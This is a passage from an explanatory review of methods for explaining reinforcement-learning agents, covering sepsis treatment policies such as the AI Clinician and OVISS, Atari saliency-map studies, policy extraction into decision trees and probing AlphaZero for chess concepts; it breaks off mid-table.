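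They are right that one patient in a re-creation cannot show that the original policy is dangerous, but the critics can cast doubt on the estimate of 84.5 without showing that. If a method can rank never treating patients above intensive care, a high score from that method is weak evidence, even if the error for the AI policy has another cause.

Two further checks in Komorowski and colleagues' reply are less reassuring than they seem. They simulated patients under the doctors' own policy and predicted a death rate of 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. The simulation used probabilities calculated from those doctors' decisions, so it doesn't test what would happen under a new policy. They also report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. This shows that the recommended treatment is seldom new to doctors, but if they chose it only 5%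 of the time, they would match the recommendations three times in a row in only one of 8,000 cases.

The original paper also reported, as evidence for the AI Clinician, that patients whose doses were closest to its recommendations had the lowest death rate, and that the rate rose as the doses diverged in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for a policy they had trained in a similar way and found the same U shape. They also found a U for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, and for vasopressors they couldn't tell the three policies apart. The sickest patients receive by far the largest doses, while four of the five dose levels in the grid are small by comparison. Almost any policy's doses will therefore be furthest from those given to the patients most likely to die.

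Researchers can check some of a policy's advice without estimating the policy's value. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure, and counted how often the AI Clinician recommended them. Doctors had made one of the four decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records, and the AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079. Retraining it with a 30-point penalty for each dangerous decision reduced the number to 18,929, which was still only 12% lower than the doctors' number.

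Their counts also provide context for Jeter and colleagues' patient. When mean blood pressure was below 55 mmHg, doctors had given no vasopressor and little or no fluid 54% of the time. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may tolerate low pressure in patients who are otherwise fairly well. An agent trained on such records could easily learn to leave low pressure untreated without having access to what the doctors observed about each patient.

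The same study estimated the policy's value at 99.5 before retraining and 90 after, and the doctors' at 0. If the reward was still 100 for survival and −100 for death, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost no patients died, and a value of 0 would mean that half did. About 19% of patients in the original Boston data died within 90 days, so neither implied death rate looks believable.

### What doctors did with the explanations

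Komorowski and colleagues' original explanation of their AI Clinician was global. They trained random forests to predict from a patient's data whether doctors had given each drug and whether the AI Clinician would, then ranked the inputs by importance. They concluded that the AI Clinician relied on medically sensible inputs. Jeter and colleagues objected that this didn't explain any individual dose. Komorowski and colleagues agreed in their reply, saying they had meant only to show which inputs mattered overall.

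A doctor at the bedside needs a local explanation. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) showed doctors the five facts about a patient that were closest to the average for the patient's state. This faithfully explains why the program put the patient in that state, but not why patients in that state should get a particular dose. A normal temperature could top the list because it is typical of the group, even if it has no bearing on the treatment. Several doctors in the study commented that the listed facts did not seem physiologically plausible.

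In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor for patients described on a computer. After four practice cases, each doctor saw 12 cases across four conditions: the patient's data alone, the data with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the data with the AI Clinician's recommendation, and the data with both the recommendation and its explanation. The table shows how much the doses for the same patients differed from those prescribed with the data alone.

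| Added information | Fluid (mL/hour) | p-value | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI recommendation and explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The AI's recommendation changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no further effect. Perhaps the recommendation alone had already persuaded everyone it could, or doctors found the explanation unconvincing. Because the cases had no agreed right answer, the experiment can't show whether the doctors' reliance on the AI was calibrated trust or overreliance.

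Recommendations also affected how much prescriptions varied between doctors. Prescriptions became more alike when the suggested dose was lower than doctors would otherwise have given, but more varied when it was higher, presumably because some doctors followed the suggestion and others did not. A hospital that used recommendations to make treatment more consistent might therefore succeed for some patients but make treatment less consistent for others.

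Afterwards, doctors rated the explanations' usefulness from 1 to 5. Trainees gave an average of 2.22 and senior doctors 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor had followed the explained recommendations. A developer who chose between explanations by questionnaire could easily pick one that had no effect on treatment.

The same group tested more realistic conditions in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024). Nineteen doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while they examined a mannequin in a simulated intensive care unit. Each treated six patients, first prescribing doses and then seeing AI advice, after which they could change their minds. The researchers had invented the advice and made it dangerous in two of the six cases. Four explanations appeared around it on a large screen:

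- a sentence on how much higher the recommended action's Q-value was than those of the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five most important facts about the patient
- the three past cases that had most influenced the recommendation

A Q-value difference is closer to the policy's actual reason for choosing a dose than a list of typical facts. But in a real system, uncertainty in the records would make the difference uncertain too. A doctor could not tell from the gap of about 15 points in the earlier invented example whether the program had learned it from thousands of patients or from a handful.

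Doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe (p = 0.002). Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Doctors fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 19 doctors, the study was too small to rule out a real difference.

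There is a more basic reason not to conclude that explanations can't help doctors spot dangerous advice. To keep the design simple, the researchers showed doctors the same explanations for each patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Doctors had little to gain by studying them, because nothing in them could distinguish a dangerous dose from a reasonable one. An AI's explanations may also give no sign of its errors in practice, but other cases are worth testing too.

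Doctors' ratings of the four explanations did not correlate with how often they had looked at each one. This is weaker evidence against questionnaires than the prescriptions in the earlier experiment, because doctors might need only a glance to understand a good explanation.

A larger experiment suggests that doctors can benefit from advice they don't follow. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then asked 228 American critical-care physicians to make six complex decisions with one of three types of advice, which differed in how much of the reasoning they left to the physician.

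Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. Had they always followed the recommendations, they would have been right only 31.8% of the time. They must therefore have corrected at least 36% of the bad recommendations (24.5 of the 68.2 in every 100 decisions), and more if they rejected any good ones. Physicians given less prescriptive advice did significantly worse, at 42.9%.

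Sivaraman and colleagues think weak advice probably helped by prompting physicians to reconsider their assessment. A clear recommendation may be easier to disagree with than a set of considerations, though the percentages alone don't show this. They also don't show how well the physicians would have done without advice, so the simple recommendations might have helped them or just harmed them less. The percentages also depend on how the researchers determined the optimal treatment, which is difficult when doctors disagree.

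### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a study known as OVISS, examines when to start vasopressin, a narrower question than the AI Clinician addressed. Doctors usually treat septic shock first with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may later add a second one, vasopressin, but there is little evidence from trials about when to add it.

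The researchers trained a policy on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the policy chose whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, norepinephrine dose and a score for organ failure. The hourly blocks and short-term rewards address two of the objections to the AI Clinician, and with two actions instead of 25, the policy matches doctors' decisions more often. The researchers tested the policy on 628 other Californian patients and on 10,217 patients at 227 hospitals elsewhere.

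To make the rule easier to understand, they calculated SHAP values for the times when it recommended starting vasopressin. The four most important inputs were the time since shock began, the organ-failure score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. They also compared the typical patient when doctors started vasopressin with the typical patient when the rule would have started it. The figures below, from the 10,217 patients, are medians except in the first row.

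| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would receive vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Organ-failure score (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

This shows doctors that the learned rule treats many more patients and starts when they are less ill. This global explanation is useful because experts can compare it with what is known about the drug. But doctors could not apply the rule from it, because neither the medians nor the list of inputs specifies when a particular patient should start. Three simple rules that doctors could apply, such as starting when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7, were associated with more deaths than the doctors' actual decisions. All three wait for a later or more severe stage than the learned rule usually does. A simple rule with a threshold near 0.2 would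 have been a fairer test of whether the learned rule's complexity is necessary.

Using weighted importance sampling, the learned rule's estimated reward was 31 points higher than that of the doctors' decisions (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). For the 628 Californian patients alone, the interval was −48 to 129, too wide to tell whether the rule was better or worse. In a separate analysis of the other hospitals, adjusted for patients' recorded condition over time, patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

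The association with fewer deaths is sensitive to the researchers' choices. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour blocks, weighted every part of the reward equally, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. At the Pittsburgh hospitals, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01, when they added information about the hospital and the intensive care unit.

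Adjustment can only account for differences that appear in the records. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and they acknowledge that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring. Suppose vasopressin has no effect on survival, but attentive teams follow the rule more often and, for other reasons, lose fewer patients. In the invented figures below, patients treated according to the rule still survive more often.

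| | Treated by the rule | Deaths | Not treated by the rule | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive teams (35% die) | 700 | 245 | 300 | 105 |
| Other teams (48% die) | 300 | 144 | 700 | 336 |
| All | 1,000 | 389 | 1,000 | 441 |

The odds ratio is (389 / 611) / (441 / 559), or 0.81, the same as in the study.

Kalimouttou and colleagues measured how strong such a hidden factor would have to be with a statistic called the E-value. For a common outcome like death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the ratio of the risks. Here that is 0.9, and its inverse, r, is 1.11. The E-value is

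r + √(r × (r − 1)) = 1.11 + 0.35 = 1.46

A hidden variable could therefore explain the whole association if it changed both the chance of being treated according to the rule and the risk of death by a factor of 1.46. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would make the result statistically insignificant. Differences of that size between medical teams, or between kinds of infection, are plausible.

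The researchers also looked for signs of confounding by testing whether following the rule was associated with something it should not affect, whether patients died in an odd- or even-numbered block of time. They found no significant association, but the interval for the odds ratio (0.94 to 1.44) is wide enough to allow for a substantial bias.

A randomized trial would remove this problem by assigning patients by chance to treatment with or without the rule's advice. The two groups would then have about the same share of attentive teams and easily treated infections, and would also be similar in ways nobody had thought to record. A trial would also show how often doctors follow the advice, which records made before the rule existed cannot show. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for such trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. Nagendran and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a prospective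 evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way.

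## Atari agents: testing what saliency maps say about behaviour

Games are a good place to test whether explanations of reinforcement-learning agents are true, because a researcher can restart a game from any moment, change one thing and watch what happens. Doctors can't treat the same sepsis patient twice to find out whether another dose would have worked better. Many of the tests use Atari 2600 video games, which the agents play from the images on the screen.

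An agent's action is harder to explain than a classifier's output because most of the reasons for it lie in the future. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and scores by knocking bricks out. Strong agents often hit the same part of the wall until they have dug a tunnel through it. The ball then bounces around behind the wall and knocks out bricks quickly. A shot at the edge of the wall makes sense only because of how the ball will bounce, what the agent will do next and how many points will follow, and a saliency map of the current screen doesn't show any of these.

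*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts their methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of play or a single action. For the Breakout agent, rules for where to move the paddle would explain the policy. An account of how the agent came to dig a particular tunnel would explain a sequence, and a reason for moving left at one moment would explain an action. Researchers have no agreed classification, and other surveys divide the field differently. Saulières also notes that counterfactual explanations are less common for agents than one might expect.

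### Blurring part of the screen

Saliency maps explain single actions. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found that gradient maps, like those researchers use on X-rays, looked poor on Atari screens. They blurred a small patch of the screen instead, gave the altered image to the network and measured how much its output changed. Repeating this every five pixels on an 80×80 image takes 256 blurred copies of each frame. The altered image is:

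blurred image = I × (1 − M) + A × M

Here I is the original image and A is a blurred copy of all of it. M is a mask that is strongest at the centre of the patch, at position (i, j), and fades to zero around it. The saliency of that position is:

S(i, j) = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

where uₐ is the network's score for action a on the original image and u′ₐ is its score on the blurred one. A final function converts these scores to probabilities. The agents also estimate their future reward, and a second map shows how much blurring each patch changes that estimate.

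Suppose an agent playing Pong, a simple form of table tennis, can move up, move down or stay. The scores below are invented.

| Image | Up | Down | Stay | Saliency | Probability of moving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | | 73% |
| Ball blurred | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 33% |
| Points display blurred | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 73% |

Blurring the ball changes two scores by 1 each, so its saliency is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. Blurring the points display raises all three scores by 1, so its saliency is 1.5. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so blurring the display doesn't change how the agent plays. Greydanus and colleagues used the scores because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities, but a bright region in these maps doesn't always affect the choice of action.

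Researchers trained agents on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders and watched saliency videos of three games. The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From ordinary videos, the researchers had thought the agent lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the agent prepared this shot, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the opponent was predictable.

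This explanation may be right, but the method blurs only the current frame, and these agents also have a memory of earlier frames. An agent with the ball's path in memory could rely on it heavily and still show little saliency around the ball. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters. They could have tested their explanation by changing the opponent's behaviour and checking whether the agent still won.

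### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Few researchers ran such tests. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about agents. Those papers made 46 claims. In all 46, the researchers took bright regions to show what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with any further evidence.

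Some of the claims were impossible to test. One was that an agent playing a submarine game had seen a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. It is unclear what observation could show that the agent had not misunderstood. One of the three better-supported claims was that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. The researchers who made this claim tested it by putting an extra pellet next to the route. The agent left the pellet and continued its usual moves, as would be expected if it had memorised them.

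Atrey and colleagues recommend that every claim specify which objects are salient, what this implies the agent has learned, and what behaviour results. A researcher can then change the state of the game and check whether the agent behaves as predicted. The team prefers this to altering pixels because blurring a patch creates a screen that never occurs in the real game, and the network's response to it may reveal little about normal play.

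They tested three of their own claims in versions of two Atari games that let them move objects and change the displayed score. They made gradient maps, blur maps and object maps. To make an object map, they covered a whole object with the background colour and measured how much the Q-values changed.

In Breakout, the saliency maps were bright around a tunnel in the brick wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, a tunnel should be about equally bright anywhere in the wall. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the paddle and ball to the far left. The saliency pattern still did not carry over. The saliency depended on where the tunnel was, so it was not evidence of a general ability to recognise tunnels.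 They did not report where the agent aimed after the change, so it might still have aimed at tunnels on the left.

**The score in Amidar.** In this maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The agent might have learned that a rising score brings reward, or it might have been using the score to look up its place in a memorised route. The researchers changed the display in four ways:

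- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
- They made it count down from 3,000.

All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, so the score display influenced its play. But the object saliency of the score followed almost the same course as in an unaltered game, and the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27. The saliency map was right that the score mattered to the agent's play, but a person watching the map could not have told whether the agent was playing well or badly.

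In Amidar, enemies seemed brighter on the saliency maps when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for them. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and object saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.04. The blur maps showed a weak correlation in the expected direction for all five enemies in ordinary play, from −0.19 to −0.32, although the researchers reported none. This correlation largely disappeared when they moved the enemies, so something else in the game had probably made enemies both closer and brighter.

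Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory because they can suggest a hypothesis about an agent but can't confirm it. They studied only two games and one type of agent, so other agents might pass the same tests. Their results are stronger evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. For example, if an agent responds only to tunnels on the right, a faithful map should be dim when the tunnel is on the left.

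Practice seems to have changed slowly. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps as mainly an exploratory tool in this field, and identifies only two studies that analysed them systematically. One of these found that Atari agents' saliency maps grew more similar to human players' gaze patterns during training, and that this similarity was associated with better play.

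### Which reward decided the choice

None of these maps shows what the agent expects to gain. Reward decomposition does, by splitting the expected reward into types. In a strategy game, for example, the agent might gain points for damage to enemy units and lose points for damage to its own. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes an agent that receives each type of reward separately and learns a Q-value for each:

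Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Here c runs over the types of reward, and Q_c(s, a) is a Q-value that counts only rewards of type c. The sum is exact if every Q_c is calculated for the same future behaviour, because adding rewards up by type gives the same total as adding them all at once. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total.

Suppose an agent must choose between attacking and retreating. The values are invented.

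| Type of reward | Attack | Retreat | Attack minus retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the enemy | 60 | 35 | +25 |
| Damage to own units | −40 | −10 | −30 |
| Resources collected | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Total Q-value | 30 | 33 | −3 |

The agent retreats because retreating has a total value of 33 and attacking has 30. Damage to its own units decided the choice, since without that row attacking would have won by 70 to 43. Damage to the enemy has the largest value for both actions, but it favours attacking, so a person looking for the reason should compare the two actions row by row rather than look for the largest value.

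The paper displays these numbers as "reward bars", one for each type of reward and each action. It also makes a separate saliency map for each bar, because the network may use different parts of the screen to predict different rewards. A map for "damage to own units" is easier to interpret than a map for the whole decision, but it has the same weaknesses as other saliency maps.

The bars are faithful in the same way as the pneumonia model's curves, because the agent chooses by adding up exactly these numbers. But they don't show why the network predicts 40 points of damage, or whether that prediction is right. In this example, a 4-point error in one estimate would be enough to reverse the choice.

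The designer also needs a reward that divides into meaningful types. The AI Clinician's reward was survival alone, so a chart of reward types would have shown only one bar per treatment. The reward in the vasopressin study combined survival with blood pressure, lactate and other measures, so splitting it could have given doctors more to compare than a single Q-value.

### Copying the agent into a decision tree

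Policy extraction aims to explain an agent's whole policy by training a readable model to imitate the agent. The best-known example is VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), which produces a decision tree.

The simplest approach is to record the agent's games and train a decision tree to predict its action in each state. But a tree that copies most actions correctly can still play badly, because a single mistake may lead to a state the agent never reached, for which the tree has no training examples. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, looks up the original agent's action in each state the tree reaches, and trains a new tree with those examples added. It also gives more weight to states where, according to the Q-values, a wrong move would greatly reduce future reward.

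If the tree then replaces the network, its branches are a completely faithful explanation of how it plays. It is also much easier to prove things about a tree than about a network, for example that it will never take a certain action in a certain kind of state. If the network keeps playing and the tree only explains it, the explanation is wrong wherever the two disagree.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) measured how much such copying can reduce reward. They trained agents with three common methods (PPO, DQN and A2C) and fitted trees to the agents' recorded moves, without the extra rounds of play that VIPER uses. The table gives each tree's reward as a share of the original agent's.

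| Game | PPO | DQN | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | about 100% | about 100% | uninformative |
| Road Runner | 102.7% | 98.9% | uninformative |
| Lunar Lander | 81.8% | 45.6% | 55.0% |

The A2C agents for the two Atari games had learned to repeat a single action throughout, which any model can copy.

In Lunar Lander, the player fires engines to land a spacecraft gently. The tree for the DQN agent chose the same action as the agent in 78% of states but earned less than half the agent's reward. A logistic regression chose the same action in only 73% of states but earned almost twice the agent's reward. Agreement is therefore a poor guide to how well a copy plays. The regression is also a doubtful explanation of why the agent lands badly, because it lands so much better itself.

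The trees that kept nearly all the reward are hard to learn anything from. The program compresses each Atari screen into 16 numbers, which the tree uses to choose an action. In one example, Ms. Pac-Man takes action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. These steps are easy to follow, but they don't show whether she is chasing a pellet or running from a ghost. The Lunar Lander trees use quantities with a clear meaning, such as the craft's downward speed, but they lost the most reward. The published drawings also show only the top three levels of each tree, although the researchers tested the full trees.

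Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out what the Ms. Pac-Man tree would do in four states and to rate how much they trusted it. This tests whether people can follow a flow chart, but not whether they understand the network that the tree imitates or could predict its play without doing the calculations.

### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

A tree is more informative if it uses named objects instead of numbered features. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that reach a decision in steps a person can inspect:

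1. A program lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. Simple functions calculate relations from this list, such as the speed of the ball or the vertical distance between two objects.
3. A small network learns to play from these relations, and the researchers then convert it to a decision tree.

They used this design to find a fault in agents that play Pong. The built-in opponent always follows the ball, so its paddle is usually at about the same height as the ball. An agent can therefore play well by copying the height of the opponent's paddle, without using the ball's position.

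Suppose the ball is at height 40 and the opponent's paddle is at 41. An agent that follows the paddle goes to almost the same place as one that follows the ball. Now suppose the opponent returns the ball and then stops moving, and the ball flies up to height 70. The agent that follows the ball goes to 70, while the agent that follows the paddle stays at 41 and misses.

Ordinary deep agents scored well at Pong, and their importance maps appeared to show sensible reasons for their moves. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, a deep agent could not catch the ball. A map can show that the opponent's paddle matters, but this wouldn't look like a fault, because a good player might also watch the opponent. In the concept-based agent, a person can see that a decision depends on the distance between the two paddles, which is a much clearer warning.

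Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test, because the agent had never trained on a screen with only one paddle and might have failed for that reason. Delfosse and colleagues also used a version of the game in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after each return, as in the example above. This keeps the screen looking normal but breaks the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball.

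The researchers corrected the fault by removing the opponent's position from the distance calculation, so that the agent had to learn from the ball. This repair resembles deleting the asthma curve from the pneumonia model. Across nine Atari games, their agents scored about as well as, or better than, ordinary deep agents.

These results depend on good information about the objects. In the main experiments, a separate tool supplied the objects' positions, so the agents did not have to find them in the image. Someone also has to choose which relations to include. In Pong it is safe to leave out colour, but a Ms. Pac-Man agent needs it to tell dangerous ghosts from vulnerable ones.

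Greydanus and colleagues had already suspected that their Pong agent depended too much on its opponent, though they thought it had memorised a series of moves. Their claim is one of 43 in Atrey and colleagues' review that nobody had backed with further evidence.

### Whether people understand the agents better

Some early evidence favoured saliency maps. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on screens with extra pixels at the top that gave away an expert player's move, and report that the maps helped non-experts recognise when an agent was relying on these hints. But this shortcut is unusually easy to see. The pixels are not part of the game, so highlighting there is suspicious, as it would be on a letter in the corner of an X-ray. Highlighting on the opponent's paddle in Pong is harder to judge because the paddle is relevant to play.

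*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) asked people to predict what a Pac-Man agent would do next. Those who saw object saliency maps and those who saw plain screenshots predicted equally well. Participants could evidently read the maps, though, because in a separate task they matched them to the right situations in the game fairly well.

More recent studies have tried explanations that show relationships or compare behaviour. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) explains agents in a strategy game with diagrams of how the numbers of different units affect one another. In one diagram, more blue barracks lead to more blue archers, which lead to fewer red heavy units. Eight experienced players predicted what would happen a few steps later. All eight answers were correct with the diagrams, compared with four of eight with SHAP values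 and the chance to look back at earlier states. The questions differed between the two conditions.

If each player answered one question under each condition, four did better with the diagrams and none did worse. By chance alone, all four differences would go in the same direction one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and say it was too small for statistical comparisons. The players gave the diagrams average trust ratings above 4 out of 5, but the ratings don't show whether the players would have noticed a wrong diagram. The diagrams model the agent's behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues say they don't show its internal reasoning.

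Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, ran a much larger test with 280 people recruited online. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a small board, and corrected its moves. A program then proposed a new policy that matched their corrections more closely, and most participants decided whether to accept it. The new policy was often worse across the 18 test boards, because a correction that helps on one board can do harm on others.

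One group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected. Another group saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. When the new policy was worse overall, 42.0% of the first group's choices were correct, compared with 72.7% of the second group's. The first group did better at recognising improvements on the original board, with 89.8% correct against 77.7%.

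The second group also showed signs of calibrated trust. At the end, participants could let the agent play for a bonus or play for it themselves. The second group was the only one in which participants who chose the agent had significantly better agents than those who did not.

Most of this would not have shown up in the ratings. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their demonstrations, at 4.98 and 4.90. People who saw the original board gave higher ratings for how well the demonstration showed the effect of their feedback, even though they had accepted most of the harmful updates.

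This method would be harder to use outside an experiment. The program found the most revealing board by scoring both policies with the correct reward, and anyone who could do that would already know which policy was better without asking a person. A practical version could look for boards where the two policies behave differently, without knowing which is right. Solomon and colleagues did not test whether people would judge as well from those boards.

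## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

People could understand the concept-based Pong agent because its designers had chosen its concepts, such as the speed of the ball, before training. An agent that plays better than any person may rely on ideas that no designer would think to list. Researchers have looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays chess at that level and learned without human games.

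### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a deep network with a search. The network f takes a chess position z₀, including the moves that led to it, and has two outputs:

(p, v) = f(z₀)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is the expected result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The search plays out possible moves and replies, runs the network on the resulting positions, and goes deeper into the lines that look best.

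Suppose the network gives a bishop move a probability of 60% and a queen move 20%, but the search finds that the bishop move leads to positions worth about −0.1 and the queen move to positions worth about 0.3. AlphaZero will probably play the queen move.

AlphaZero trains by playing against itself. The training program adjusts the network's weights so that p moves closer to the moves the search favoured and v moves closer to the results of the games. A better network makes the next searches stronger, and those searches provide better examples to learn from.

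A full explanation of why AlphaZero moved its queen would have to include all the network's weights and the thousands of positions it searched. A human player would explain the move with a concept, such as an exposed king. That explanation is faithful to AlphaZero only if something in AlphaZero corresponds to the concept.

### Reading known concepts with a probe

As the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a concept from one layer's activations, without changing the network.

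Suppose a layer has two units. Its activations are (3, 1) and (4, 2) in two positions where the player has both bishops, and (1, 2) and (2, 3) in two positions where one bishop is gone. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 2, 2, −1 and −1, so a probe with weights (1, −1) separates the two kinds of position. The concept "both bishops" then corresponds to the direction (1, −1) in activation space, and positions further along it score higher for the concept. A direction can combine many units, which matters because one unit often helps represent several unrelated features.

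McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human concepts in the network. They took some concepts from the formula that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, uses to evaluate positions, and programmed 116 others themselves. For each concept, they trained a separate probe for every layer at many stages of AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested the probes on other positions.

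The probes predicted many of the concepts well. For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on the raw position and on an untrained network. These probes did poorly for many concepts, so training had made the information easier to read. The researchers also fitted simple formulas that predict v from a few concepts, to see which concepts correlated with the network's evaluation. Most of the basic concepts appeared early in the million steps of training.

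| Training steps | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the total worth of the pieces) and space begin to help predict v |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to help too |
| About 32,000 | Probe accuracy starts to rise quickly for many concepts |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network adopts standard opening moves |
| 128,000 | The worth of each piece, estimated from v, is close to what players learn as beginners |

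Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the authors, studied games between versions from different stages of training before seeing the other results. The version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 in all 100 games, and he thought this was because it evaluated material better. He attributed the next improvement mainly to king safety. His judgement supports the order in the table, although it comes from one expert.

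Concepts that appear in one trained network may not explain the choices of another. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks' replies in a well-known opening where experts consider two defences about equally good. Two networks gave one defence a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the alternative nearly as high a probability.

A probe shows that information is present in a layer, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. In the same study, probes could recover Stockfish's score for the mix of pieces on each side from AlphaZero's early layers, but not from the last layer of the network's main body. The score also contributed almost nothing to predicting AlphaZero's value estimate, v. Someone who saw only the early-layer results might have wrongly used this concept to explain AlphaZero's moves.

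Researchers can test whether a chess network uses a particular component by disabling or altering it and checking whether the moves change. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions such a study of Maia-3, a network that predicts human players' moves. Disabling parts of the network showed that one small component helps suppress aimless knight moves.

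Probes can also detect only concepts that someone has already defined, a limit that matters more for a superhuman player because it may use concepts humans don't know. For most of the concepts McGrath and colleagues tested, probe accuracy stopped rising around the middle of AlphaZero's 20 layers. They infer that the later layers either select moves or compute features that weren't on their list.

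### Finding concepts that have no name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find some of those missing features and teach them to people. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero from late in training favoured different moves. The stronger version was 75 points higher on Elo, the chess rating scale, so it would be expected to score about 61% against the other. In such positions, it may be using something it learned late.

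The search provides a preferred line of play from each position, as well as worse lines that AlphaZero considered and rejected. If a concept is the reason for the preferred line, it should be more strongly present there. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for a direction v (a different v from the expected result above) that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every move t

zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the layer's activations after move t of the preferred line and of a worse line, respectively. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and minimising it tends to leave most of them at zero. When the plan is to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality reverses.

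The formula as printed has a trivial solution, because a v of all zeros satisfies every inequality. The example below avoids this by requiring the preferred line to score at least 1 point higher. In the example, the layer has two units and each line has two moves.

| | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
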